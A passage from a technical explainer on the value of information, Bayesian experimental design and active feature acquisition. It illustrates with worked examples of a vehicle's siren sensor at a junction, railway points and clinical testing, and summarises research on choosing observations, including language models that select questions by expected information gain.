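The sensor's value is highest, at 1.996, when *p* = 0.002, where the two actions are equally good without the sensor. The sensor prevents crashes below that point and delays above it. A designer who looked only at the sensor's value would rate it about twice as highly where it prevents delays as where it prevents crashes. If the losses are right, this rating is correct, because the delay at a thousand junctions adds up to a greater loss than one crash. But a designer who wants to know whether a sensor makes the system safer should also count how many unacceptable actions it prevents.

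Increasing the penalty for a crash does not fix this. With *p* = 0.001 and a penalty of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the sensor's value only doubles, to 1.998, because the vehicle now yields at every junction even without it. When a safe action is available, the penalty for taking it limits the value of any sensor. There is no such limit when no action is safe in every situation. If opening the tiger's door carried a penalty of 1,000 instead of 100, perfect information would be worth 505 instead of 55.

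### A hazard that is missing from the model

The calculation so far used the true probability of an emergency vehicle. Suppose the system does the calculation itself, using a model that contains no emergency vehicles, like that of the driving agent trained in a simulator without ambulances. It gives them probability 0, so it estimates that driving on has an expected loss of 0, when the true expected loss is 10 per junction. A siren sensor cannot reduce an estimated loss of 0, so the system values the sensor at 0.

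| Change | What the vehicle does | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always drives on | 10 |
| Designer adds the hazard to the model | Always yields | 2 |
| Designer also adds the siren sensor | Yields only when there is a siren | 0.02 |

Most of the improvement comes from learning that the hazard exists, which saves 8 and requires no sensor. The sensor then saves the other 1.98. Adding the sensor alone might save nothing, because if the vehicle gives the hazard a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the evidence. The vehicle would then register the siren and drive on. The designer could avoid this with a fixed rule to yield whenever there is a siren, but a designer who writes such a rule already knows about the hazard.

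Giving a hazard far too low a probability causes nearly as much trouble as giving it zero. If the system estimates that an emergency vehicle comes at one in 10,000 junctions, it drives on and puts the sensor's value at about 0.1. At the true rate of one in 100, the sensor would save it 9.98, about a hundred times as much. So a designer has to identify the hazard first, then calculate VoI with a model that includes it at a realistic rate. Such a model usually has to come from outside the system, for instance from incident records or an overseer's reports.

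Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, studied how, in general, such gains divide between awareness and information. The *value of awareness* is the improvement from taking all possible states into account when choosing an action. In the paper's simplest example, two states are equally likely and the decision-maker knows of only one. A plan made for that state alone yields 2 if it occurs and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1. A decision-maker who knew of both states and could see which was true would average 2, a total gain of 1. If a single plan can yield 2 in both states, the whole gain comes from awareness. If every unit gained in one state means losing a unit in the other, hedging does not raise the average and the whole gain comes from information.

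Quiggin proved that the two values have a constant sum across all convex sets of options with the same best outcome in each state, so when one rises, the other falls by the same amount. The proof assumes that an unaware decision-maker knows of just one state, with a probability equal to that of the state itself. The junction doesn't meet that condition, but its losses follow a similar pattern. If yielding caused a loss of 8 instead of 2, learning of the hazard would reduce the loss by only 2, and the sensor would reduce it by another 7.92. When caution causes only a small loss, a designer gains most by making sure that the system's model includes the hazard, but the sensor matters more when that loss is large.

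The rule that free information can't hurt can also fail when an agent is unaware of some events. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can have negative value for such an agent, even if its beliefs about every event it is aware of are correct, because it misinterprets what it learns.

### Ruling out observations from a diagram

Probabilities for rare hazards are hard to estimate, but a designer can sometimes dismiss a candidate observation without them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that needs only a *causal influence diagram*, a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects, with special nodes for the decision and the utility. An arrow into the decision means the system can observe the node at the other end before it acts.

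The test asks whether a candidate *X* could still provide information about the utility once the decision and all the other observations are known. If it could not, *X* is worthless whatever the probabilities and utilities are. *X* must also be something that the decision does not affect, since the system has to observe it first, and the only utility that counts is utility the decision can influence. In symbols, the designer draws an arrow from *X* to the decision *D* and discards *X* if

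*X* ⊥ *U* | *D*, other observations,

where *U* is the utility downstream of *D*. The symbol ⊥ stands for *d-separation*, which means that no path in the diagram carries information between the two nodes. Three rules determine whether a path does:

- A chain of causes stops carrying information if the system knows an intermediate step.
- A path through a common cause stops carrying information if the system knows that cause.
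- A path through a common effect carries information only if the system knows the effect or something that follows from it.

The last rule is less obvious than the others. Burglars and earthquakes are unrelated, but either can set off an alarm. Someone who hears the alarm and then learns there was an earthquake has less reason to suspect a burglar.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the test with an app that recommends how many calories a person should eat to become fitter. The ideal number depends on physical activity, which the app cannot measure, so it uses a step count instead. Adding an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone would be worthless, because the only path from the estimate to the person's fitness runs through the step count, which the app already has. Physical activity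 itself passes the test, so a designer who wants to improve the app should look for a better measure of it.

In the diagram of the junction, arrows run from the emergency vehicle to the loss and to the siren. No path connects the wet road to the loss, so the moisture sensor fails the test and its value is 0 whatever the probabilities are. If wet roads lengthened the braking distance and so affected the loss, the designer would add an arrow from the wet road to the loss, and the sensor would pass.

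An observation can pass the test and still be worthless given the actual numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that for every observation that passes, some set of numbers consistent with the diagram gives it a positive value, so no test could eliminate more candidates from the diagram alone. This caution is useful for safety. For example, a siren detector passes however badly the designer underestimates the rate of emergency vehicles, as long as they appear in the diagram. If the designer leaves them out, the test eliminates the detector, just as the calculation with probability zero did.

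Van Merwijk and colleagues extended the test to the many systems that make several decisions in a row. The designer removes arrows from useless observations one at a time, and repeats the test after each removal because one useless observation can make another useless. Suppose a vehicle first uses a weather forecast to decide whether to switch on its moisture sensor, and then decides whether to yield. The moisture reading is useless for the second decision, so the designer removes its arrow. Switching on the sensor then affects nothing that matters, so the designer removes the forecast's arrow too. The final diagram is the same whatever the order of removal. An observation of the environment can be valuable if and only if its arrow remains in that diagram.

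The researchers used this test on a model in which a person suggests actions to an AI system. They confirmed that the suggestions can have value for the system, because it can learn from them what the person wants. They also released the test in pycid, an open-source library.

Their result requires the diagram to be *soluble*, meaning that the designer can always find the best rule for a later decision without knowing which rules the earlier ones followed. A system that remembers all its past observations and decisions meets this condition, but a system that forgets may not. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example with two decisions. The first decision-maker sees a coin, and the second has to name the side but sees only what the first one did. The first can pass on the result by copying the coin, so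 seeing the first decision raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1 and is worth 0.5. Carey and colleagues also proved that one condition of an existing test for diagrams that are not soluble is necessary, but whether the full test identifies every useless observation remains open.

### Observations that are valuable only together

A designer who calculates the VoI of each candidate observation separately and picks the highest can miss a valuable pair. For example, a crossover between two railway tracks has movable points at each end. A train passes safely if the two sets of points are in matching positions and derails if they are not. Each set is equally likely to be in either position, independently of the other. The loss is 1,000 if the train derails, 0 if it passes safely, and 2 if it stops before the crossover.

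Without sensors, the train stops and loses 2, because proceeding has an expected loss of 500. A sensor on just one set of points doesn't change that decision, because the other set still differs from it half the time. With both sensors, the train proceeds in the half of cases where the positions match and stops in the rest, which reduces its average loss to 1, so the sensors are worth 1 together even though each is worth 0 alone.

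This is the logical operation *exclusive or*, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Van Merwijk and colleagues use it in their proof to construct cases in which a system needs one observation to decode another. A *myopic rule*, which picks the next observation by its immediate benefit alone, would buy neither railway sensor, even if each cost only 0.3 per train and buying both gave a net gain of 0.4. The diagram test, by contrast, keeps both sensors on the list because both positions have arrows to the loss.

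The values of different observations can also overlap. At the junction, one perfect siren detector is worth 1.98, and two together are still worth 1.98. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call observations *substitutes* if each adds less value when the decision-maker has more of the others, and *complements* if each adds more. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because each alone is a weak sign of rain, but rain is likely when the two are close.

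How well a designer can choose observations under a budget depends on whether the candidates are substitutes or complements. Chen and Waggoner proved that if they are substitutes, an efficient algorithm can find a set with at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the highest achievable value. If they are complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of that value unless it evaluates a number of sets that grows exponentially with the number of candidates. This limit holds even if the observations are independent coin tosses.

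A designer can check combinations of candidates if the list is short. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, but more than a million combinations of all sizes. For longer lists, the designer needs some knowledge of how the system works. An engineer who knows why trains derail would consider the two sets of points together, without searching for the pair.

### Pricing a feature that nobody has recorded

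Calculating the value of information requires the probability of each reading in each situation. If nobody has recorded the feature, the designer has no data to estimate these probabilities. The most direct solution is to take a *pilot sample* by measuring the feature in a limited number of cases. The designer then works out the best decisions with and without the feature, and compares their losses on cases that weren't used to choose them.

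A sample too small to train a usable model can sometimes still show whether a feature would help. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, studied how to estimate how much of the variation in an outcome the best linear formula on *d* features could explain. Finding the formula takes a number of examples proportional to *d*, but estimating how well it would do can take a number proportional to only √*d* if the features are uncorrelated or their correlations are known. In their example, a researcher records 20,000 genes for a few hundred patients. That is too little data to predict the disease well, but the researcher can already compare the benefits of collecting more genetic data and collecting another kind. The shortcut needs more examples when the correlations are unknown, and they proved that it fails if the designer can assume nothing about the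 features.

*Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* (2019) recommends a pilot study that uses only previously unseen cases. The variability in the pilot's results indicates how large the main study must be, and the researchers can include the pilot cases in it.

A pilot can answer the wrong question if it measures only prediction. Zhang, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Is It Worth Collecting Additional Covariates?*, devised a test for whether an expensive feature is worth collecting. They consider an interval around the prediction that is just wide enough to contain the outcome with a fixed probability, such as 95%. The benefit of the feature is

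Δ = ζ(without the feature) − ζ(with the feature),

where ζ is half the width of the interval. The designer chooses a threshold τ to reflect the cost, and collects the feature if the data show that Δ is greater than τ. The researchers also calculate Δ for particular kinds of people, because a measurement may help with some and not with others. In US health survey data, they found that the benefit of blood tests for predicting a person's glucose tolerance varied with age and body mass index.

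Judging an observation by how much it narrows a prediction interval can overlook rare dangers, as an average error rate can. At the junction, an interval that has to contain 95% of outcomes can leave out emergencies, so a siren sensor would hardly narrow it. To judge what a safety feature is worth, the designer has to compare the losses from decisions made with and without it.

Random sampling can also undervalue an observation that matters only in rare situations. If an emergency vehicle comes once in 1,000 junctions, a pilot of 300 junctions has a 74% chance of including none, and the siren sensor would then appear worthless. The designer can instead record the sensor's readings at, say, 100 junctions with an emergency vehicle and 100 without, to estimate how often each reading occurs in each situation. The designer must weight the two groups by the true rate of emergencies, which has to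 come from another source, such as dispatch records.

*Retrospective collection* also uses cases that random sampling would rarely find. The designer goes back to past failures and comparable successes and recovers the missing feature from stored samples, raw recordings or interviews. A hospital could ask former patients with bleeding in the digestive tract whether they were taking blood thinners when they arrived. The outcomes are already known, so results come quickly. But people may misremember, and those who died cannot answer. The designer also has to recover only what somebody could have observed at the time of the decision.

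Whatever the source of the data, the comparison should account for what decision-makers already know. Doctors who ask about blood thinners may act on the answers even though the hospital's algorithm never receives them. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (2025) therefore measures the gain from the best possible use of new information over the best possible use of what existing decisions already reflect. By this measure, a new field for blood thinners might be worth a lot to an algorithm working alone but little to a hospital where doctors review its advice.

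Without data, the designer can still calculate an upper bound on what an observation is worth. This bound is the value of perfect information, and it requires only the losses and the probabilities of the situations. If the rate of emergency vehicles is uncertain, the designer can calculate the bound for every plausible rate. At the junction it never exceeds 1.996, so the designer can reject any emergency detector that costs more than this per junction without running a pilot. But the bound assumes that the vehicle yields whenever yielding is the better policy. For a vehicle that always drives on, a perfect detector saves 998*p*, or 49.9 per junction if *p* is 0.05.

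## What does Bayesian experimental design choose, and when does it choose badly?

Scientists often can't calculate the value of information, because they run an experiment before anyone knows which decisions the results will inform. Bayesian experimental design (BED) lets them compare observations by how much information each is likely to provide.

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the usual measure in 1956, for experiments whose goal "is not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world" (quoted in *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026). Such measures remained largely intractable until computers and algorithms improved, according to the survey *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024).

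### Deriving expected information gain

The designer first names a *target* θ, the unknown quantity to learn about, and gives it a prior *P*(θ). For each design *d*, which may be a sensor, a test or a question, the designer also needs a likelihood *P*(*o* | θ, *d*), the probability of each reading *o* for each value of the target. The last ingredient is a utility *U*. Nobody knows the reading when choosing the design, so the designer averages the utility over everything the model allows:

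expected utility of *d* = Σ_θ Σₒ *P*(θ) *P*(*o* | θ, *d*) *U*(θ, *o*, *d*).

VoI is what this gives if *U* is the gain from acting on the reading. Lindley instead used log *P*(θ | *o*, *d*) − log *P*(θ), which is how much the reading raises the log probability of the target's true value. Its average is the *expected information gain* (EIG):

EIG(*d*) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | *o*, *d*)].

Here H is *entropy*, the average of −log *P*, which is 0 for a certainty and 1 bit for a fair coin. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. By Bayes' rule, *P*(θ | *o*, *d*) / *P*(θ) equals *P*(*o* | θ, *d*) / *P*(*o* | *d*), so the same average can also be written as

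EIG(*d*) = H(*o* | *d*) − E[H(*o* | θ, *d*)].

The first form is the expected fall in uncertainty about the target. The second is the uncertainty about the reading, minus the part that would remain even if the target were known. In the tiger problem, the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the doors. After one listen it is 85% sure, which leaves 0.61 bits, so the EIG is 0.39 bits. The second form gives the same result. The sound is equally likely to come from either side, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, but 0.61 bits of that would remain even if the agent knew where the tiger was, because it sometimes mishears.

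An observation's EIG equals its VoI when the action is to announce a probability for each value of θ and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability announced for the true value. EIG therefore suits forecasting and measurement for its own sake. In an experiment by Gautheron and colleagues to estimate people's ability, choosing each test item by EIG cut the number of items needed by 30–40%.

### Why it is expensive to estimate

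*P*(*o* | *d*) is the hard part to compute, because it is an average of the likelihood over every value of the target. The usual estimate puts one simulation inside another. A computer draws *N* pairs of targets and readings, and for each reading draws *M* more targets to estimate how probable that reading was. If *N* and *M* are both a thousand, scoring a single design takes a million evaluations of the model. The logarithm of an estimated average also tends to be too low, which makes the EIG look too high unless *M* is large. If there are only a few possible readings, such as "yes" and "no", the inner simulation isn't needed because the computer can sum over the readings directly.

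*Amortised* methods move the expense to a training phase. Huang, Acerbi and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*, describe the standard version, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021. A neural network receives the designs and readings so far and outputs the next design. Training runs it through many simulated experiments and adjusts it to maximise a lower bound on the information from the whole sequence:

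E[ log *P*(*h* | θ₀) − log ( (1/(*L* + 1)) Σₗ *P*(*h* | θₗ) ) ].

Here *h* is the full record of an experiment, θ₀ is the value that produced it, and the sum runs over θ₀ and *L* decoys drawn from the prior. The score is high if the true value explains the record much better than the decoys do. It cannot exceed log(*L* + 1), so measuring a large gain takes many decoys. After training, the network outputs each design almost instantly. Because training scores whole sequences, the network can learn to make an observation whose benefit comes only later, which a myopic rule would miss.

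### The two sensors again

Suppose the designer at the junction takes the whole state as the target, meaning both whether an emergency vehicle is coming and whether the road is wet. A perfect moisture sensor settles a coin toss, so its EIG is 1 bit. A perfect siren sensor provides

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 = 0.081 bits,

because it usually confirms what was already 99% certain. Ranked by EIG, the moisture sensor is twelve times better. Its VoI is 0, while the siren sensor is worth 1.98 per junction.

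The designer can correct the ranking by making the emergency vehicle the only target. The siren sensor then scores 0.081 bits and the moisture sensor 0. But this works only because the designer has already identified the safety-relevant distinction, and the losses still don't affect the scores. If driving on in front of an emergency vehicle caused a loss of 1 instead of 1,000, driving on would always be the best choice and the siren sensor would be worthless, but its EIG would still be 0.081 bits.

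This matters most when choosing between sensors that make different kinds of mistake. One siren detector might miss a tenth of emergency vehicles but never give a false alarm, while another detects every emergency vehicle but gives a false alarm at a tenth of the junctions without one.

| Detector | EIG about the emergency vehicle | Expected loss per junction | VoI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 10%, no false alarms | 0.069 bits | 1.02 | 0.98 |
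| No misses, 10% false alarms | 0.033 bits | 0.22 | 1.78 |

The first detector provides twice as much information, but a vehicle that relies on it crashes at one junction in a thousand. The second causes some needless stops but no crashes. Expected information gain (EIG) wrongly ranks the first detector higher because it counts a missed ambulance and a needless stop only as prediction errors.

### How far information limits value

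Expected information gain (EIG) sets an upper limit on the value of information (VoI). Suppose that utility spans a range *R* from the worst outcome to the best, and that the target includes everything the utility depends on. Let *a*ₒ be the best action after observing *o*. Before the observation, *a*ₒ had no higher expected utility than the action the system would have taken without it. VoI is therefore at most the average increase in *a*ₒ's expected utility from observing *o*.

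That rise comes entirely from the change in probabilities. It can't exceed *R* times the *total variation distance*, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says this distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones, in nats. The average of KL over all readings is the EIG, and an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. Hence

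VoI ≤ *R* √(EIG / 2).

An observation that provides no information about the target therefore has no value. But the bound is too loose to be much use when the stakes are large. For the siren sensor, *R* is 1,000 and the EIG is 0.056 nats, so the bound is about 167, while the true value is 1.98. For the moisture sensor, with the whole state as the target, the bound is 589, while the true value is 0. The bound guarantees that a sensor at this junction has a value below 2 only if its EIG is below eight millionths of a nat. So a designer can't dismiss an observation as unimportant to safety just because it provides little information, unless it provides almost none.

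### Choosing a language model's questions

Information is a better guide when all mistakes are about equally bad, as they are in the game 20 Questions. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) used EIG to choose the questions that a language model asks. At each turn, the model lists possible answers, and the method deletes any that conflict with earlier replies and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes questions and estimates how probable each reply would be for each possible answer. The method calculates each question's EIG from these estimates and asks the question with the highest EIG.

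The second form of EIG makes this work. In the paper's example, the player tries to identify a celebrity. The answer to "Is this person European?" is hard to predict (0.97 bits) but clear once the player knows who the person is (0.17 bits), so the question scores 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as hard to predict (0.89 bits), but knowing who the person is hardly helps (0.88 bits), so that question scores only 0.01 bits.

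The researchers tested six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things, with a language model also giving the replies. On average, the method raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the model to ask good questions. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, including versions with one part of the method changed.

| Method (GPT-4o) | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
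|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Prompting, with written reasoning first | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Ignoring how noisy the reply would be | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Keeping answers that conflict with earlier replies | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Model picks the question by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |

Much of the benefit evidently comes from removing contradicted answers. Without that step, the calculation starts from wrong beliefs, and on two of the three sets it does worse than no calculation.

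*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) trains this behaviour into the model. The reward combines the EIG of each question with a bonus for a correct guess and a small penalty for every other turn. The trained model needs no extra calculation when it plays, so it is 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. Training more than doubled the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters, but added only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants for one with 14 billion. The trained models beat Hartmann and colleagues' own version of BED-LLM in two of four settings. In one of them, BED-LLM did worse than plain prompting, which never happened in Choudhury and colleagues' tests. Both studies used models from 2024, and the smaller gain for the larger model suggests that stronger models may need less help.

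Hartmann and colleagues also tested the models, without further training, on MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient before answering a clinical question. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and its rate of committing to a wrong answer fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The larger model's accuracy hardly changed, and its rate of wrong commitments rose from 20.7% to 22.2%. Skill at narrowing down a list of animals seems to carry over only weakly to knowing when it is safe to stop asking. The training reward contained no penalty for a dangerous mistake, so the models had little reason to learn when stopping is safe.

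### Putting the decision back

The most direct repair is to replace information with the quality of the decision. Huang and colleagues call their version *expected decision utility gain*:

EDUG(*d*) = E[ maxₐ E[*u*(*a*) | history, *d*, *o*] ] − maxₐ E[*u*(*a*) | history].

This is VoI, calculated again at each step of a sequence. The paper adds a way to amortise the calculation, using a network in which one part predicts outcomes and another proposes the next observation. Training rewards each proposal for the gain it produces plus a discounted share of later gains. Training could therefore credit the first of the two railway sensors, even though it has no value until the second arrives.

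In one experiment, the network chose which past patients' records to look up before recommending one of four treatments for a new patient. On synthetic data with 100 test patients, it recommended the best treatment significantly more often than five other methods, including two that chose records by information gain. In another experiment, it had 50 trials to find the three best settings for a machine learning model. It did best on all four benchmarks, and its lead was clearest in the first ten trials.

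The method is only as good as its utility function, however. In the treatment experiment, the best treatment scored 1 and every other treatment scored 0, so a slightly inferior drug counted the same as a lethal one. A designer who wants safer decisions has to define *u* so that more harmful treatments score lower.

### When somebody else acts on the data

EIG and EDUG both assume that whoever receives the data will make the best possible use of it. Often the decision belongs to a regulator with a fixed test, or to a trained model that the designer can't change. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, therefore score a design by its *usage risk*:

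usage risk(*d*) = E[ ℓ(*f*(*D*), *s*) ],

where *D* is the data the design produces, *f* is the fixed rule that turns data into an action, and ℓ is the designer's loss in situation *s*. This equals the loss under ideal decisions plus an *incompatibility cost*, the extra loss because *f* is not ideal. The designer only has to be able to run the rule on simulated data, so it can be a black box.

More information can do harm when the decision rule is fixed. Suppose a vehicle yields unless the probability of an emergency vehicle is below 0.9%. Without sensors the probability is 1%, so the vehicle yields, at a loss of 2. The designer adds a weak siren detector that detects one emergency vehicle in five and never gives a false alarm. When the detector is silent, the probability falls to 0.8%, so the vehicle drives on and its expected loss rises to 8. An ideal decision-maker would still yield, because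 with these losses yielding is better whenever the probability is above 0.2%.

Iqbal and Rainforth proved that, for a rule that acts on the probabilities of the situations, more informative data (in Blackwell's sense) never hurts if and only if the rule's expected loss is a *concave* function of those probabilities. This means that the loss at an average of two beliefs is never lower than the average of the losses at each. The vehicle fails this condition because its expected loss is 2 at a probability of 1%, but averages about 8 once the detector has split that belief into one for "silent" and one for "siren". For rules that fail the condition, neither EIG nor any other measure of uncertainty can rank every pair of experiments correctly.

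In one experiment, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods that a sceptical customer may reject. The batch has 16 zones, and each inspection destroys some units. The customer suspects four of the zones and accepts the batch only if at least 80% sure that it is good.

| How the manufacturer chooses inspections | Average loss |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.524 |
| By information gain | 0.432 |
| For the manufacturer's own best decision, using all 30 inspections | 0.414 |
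| For the customer's rule | 0.265 |

The policy designed for the customer's rule sent 96% of its first five inspections to the suspect zones, where evidence would most change the customer's mind. A policy designed for the manufacturer's own decision sent only 15% there. When the manufacturer's policy was allowed to stop early, it stopped once the manufacturer was satisfied, and the customer then accepted fewer than 1% of the batches.

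In a clinical trial example, if the experimenter designed for an ideal regulator with the same beliefs and goals, they would run no trial, because that regulator would approve the treatment without one. But the simulated regulator applied a statistical test, so running no trial would mean no approval and a benefit of 0. A two-stage trial designed for that test had an expected benefit of €57.8 million.

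For AI systems, the closest case is an experiment with two frozen image classifiers, one trained mostly on sharp views of the top of handwritten digits and the other mostly on sharp views of the bottom. At every measurement budget, the classifier in use was most accurate with measurements chosen for it and less accurate with measurements chosen for the other classifier. A similar case is the Cruise taxi's collision software, which did not use the wide-angle camera's view.

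### Designs for a model that may be wrong

All these calculations take the designer's model as true. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, instead imagine an opponent who may change the model, within a limited KL divergence of the original, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The designer picks the design that does best against this opponent. The score becomes

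I_α(*d*) = (α / (α − 1)) log Eₒ[ (E_θ[*w*^α])^(1/α) ], where *w* = *P*(*o* | θ, *d*) / *P*(*o* | *d*).

The designer sets α between 0 and 1 to express how much they trust the model. As α approaches 1, the score becomes the ordinary EIG. The same reasoning leads to a more cautious form of Bayes' rule, which raises the likelihood to the power α so that each reading shifts beliefs less.

In a simulated experiment comparing two options, the results varied more than the model assumed. The typical error of the final estimates was 0.106 with the standard method and 0.071 at the best setting of α, a third lower. In a regression problem with more extreme readings than the model assumed, the error fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. The best α differed between the two problems, and a designer has to choose α before seeing any data.

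For rare hazards, this kind of robustness points the wrong way. When α is near 1, the score is approximately

EIG − ((1 − α) / 2) × (variance of the information gained),

so it penalises an observation that usually reveals little and occasionally reveals a lot. A siren sensor does just that. At α = 0.5, the full formula still gives the perfect moisture sensor 1 bit, but the perfect siren sensor falls from 0.081 bits to 0.029. The ratio between them grows from twelve to thirty-five. The opponent attacks the information and not the vehicle, and the easiest way to make a siren sensor uninformative is to make emergencies even rarer.

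Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the likelihood with a loss function ℓ that can give less weight to suspect readings. Beliefs then follow

*P*(θ | *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) exp(−ω ℓ_θ(*o*)),

where ω sets how strongly the data count. Their *Gibbs expected information gain* is the average KL divergence of these new beliefs from the prior, with less weight on readings that look contaminated. They tested it on four problems, with corrupted readings and with a wrong assumption about noise. When the task was to locate two hidden objects from signals that were sometimes corrupted, it beat standard BED. With a slightly wrong noise model, standard BED still worked well there. In a drug dosing problem, the new method did worse than standard BED when the model was right, and often did best when it was wrong.

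### When the hazard is not in the model at all

None of these repairs can reveal a hazard to which the designer's model gives zero probability. In that case, EDUG gives the siren sensor a value of 0, as VoI does. Abdulsamad and colleagues' opponent can't introduce the hazard either, because the KL divergence is infinite if the opponent gives any probability to something the original model rules out. If the model merely underestimates the hazard, the opponent can easily choose the true rate, since a true rate of one in 100 is only 0.036 nats away from an assumed rate of one in 10,000. But the opponent chooses the rate that makes the experiment least informative, which need not be the true one.

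Barlas and colleagues' method also multiplies the prior by the new evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. The method may even make an unknown hazard harder to notice. The first siren a vehicle registers is far from anything its model predicts, and a loss function built to resist outliers would treat it as a faulty reading. The experiments in both robustness papers changed how the readings varied but not the list of possible situations, so they didn't test a missing hazard.

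Usage-aware design does help when the designer knows about the hazard but the system doesn't. The designer uses a model that includes ambulances to calculate the usage risk of a driving policy that has never encountered one. If the policy ignores sirens, the expected loss is 10 per junction with or without the sensor. The designer therefore learns, before buying the sensor, that it won't reduce the loss unless someone also changes the policy.

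## How does active feature acquisition choose measurements case by case?

Active feature acquisition (AFA) learns from past cases what to measure, whereas Bayesian experimental design needs a probabilistic model, which the designer usually has to supply. For example, a hospital could train a system on the complete records of thousands of patients. The system would then order tests for the next patient one at a time and stop when no further test is worth its cost.

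### The formal problem

Each case has *d* features, such as test results, and an unknown label *y*, such as a diagnosis. Feature *a* costs *c*ₐ. At any moment the system has bought a set *S* of features and knows their values, *x*_S. The *predictor* *f* guesses the label from *x*_S, whichever features *S* contains. The *policy* π looks at *x*_S and either buys another feature or stops. Training searches for the predictor and policy that minimise

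E[ ℓ(*f*(*x*_S), *y*) + α *c*(*S*) ], with *c*(*S*) ≤ *B* in every case,

where *S* is now the set the policy ends up with, ℓ is the loss from a wrong prediction, *c*(*S*) is the total cost of the features in *S*, and α converts cost into units of loss. Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AFABench*, call *B* a *hard budget* and α a *soft* one. A soft budget lets the policy spend more on difficult cases, but designers often find it hard to choose a sensible α. A hard budget is easier to understand, but some cases may need more than *B* allows. Most research uses one or the other.

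The predictor has to work with any subset of the features, and twenty features have more than a million subsets. Designers therefore train a single network, hiding a random selection of features in each training example. The network receives a placeholder, often zero, for each hidden value, along with a *mask* that marks which values are hidden. Without the mask, a zero placeholder looks the same as a measured zero, which is a form of state aliasing introduced by the designer. One method that Schütz and colleagues tested originally had this flaw. Adding a mask helped most on data with many zeros, although the version without one did substantially better on a set of diabetes records.

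### One episode

*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the process with a patient who arrives at hospital with chest pain. The doctor first orders a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. After seeing the result, the doctor orders coronary angiography, an invasive imaging procedure that can cause bleeding or infection, and then makes a diagnosis.

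This example uses invented numbers to show how a policy would decide. Suppose that 20 in 100 such patients are having a heart attack. A wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1, the blood test adds 0.02 to the loss, and angiography adds 0.1 and always gives the right answer. The blood test is positive for 90% of patients with a heart attack and 10% of the others, so 26 in 100 patients test positive.

| Situation | Chance of heart attack | Expected loss if the policy stops | Best action |
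|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain only | 20% | 0.20 | Order the blood test |
| Positive blood test | 69% | 0.31 | Order angiography |
| Negative blood test | 2.7% | 0.027 | Stop |

This policy has an average total of 0.066, made up of 0.02 for blood tests, 0.026 for angiography and 0.02 for wrong diagnoses. The best fixed choice, angiography for everyone, has an average total of 0.1. The policy does better because it uses angiography only on patients whose blood test leaves substantial doubt about the diagnosis.

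Aronsson and colleagues write the best policy as a recursion:

*V*(*x*_S) = min{ expected loss of stopping now, minₐ [ α*c*ₐ + E *V*(*x*_S, *x*ₐ) ] }.

*V* is the lowest expected total from this point on. The system calculates it by comparing stopping with taking each possible measurement, assuming it will act optimally afterwards. This is a POMDP in which the hidden state is the label and the values not yet measured, and a measurement reveals part of that state without changing it. Solving it exactly requires computing *V* for every subset of features and every combination of their values, so all but the smallest problems need an approximation.

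### Ways to choose the next feature

The myopic rule buys the feature with the most information about the label per unit of cost:

next feature = argmaxₐ *I*(*y*; *x*ₐ | *x*_S) / *c*ₐ.

Here *I* is the expected information gain about the label. Under a soft budget, the system usually stops when no remaining feature scores above a threshold. Some methods estimate *I* with a generative model, which samples plausible values for each missing feature and measures how much they would change the prediction. Li and Oliva (2024) explain in *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition* that such a model is useful because measuring a feature is wasteful if the system can already predict its value with confidence. Other methods train a network to estimate *I* directly, or to select the best feature without estimating *I*.

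Reinforcement learning trains the policy on simulated episodes. The agent receives a penalty of α*c*ₐ for each feature it acquires from a stored case, and a penalty equal to the prediction loss when it stops. It can in principle learn to acquire a feature whose benefit comes later. But training is difficult because the agent learns whether its prediction was right only at the end of an episode. Some designers add a reward for each acquisition that improves the prediction, but this can push the agent back towards myopic choices.

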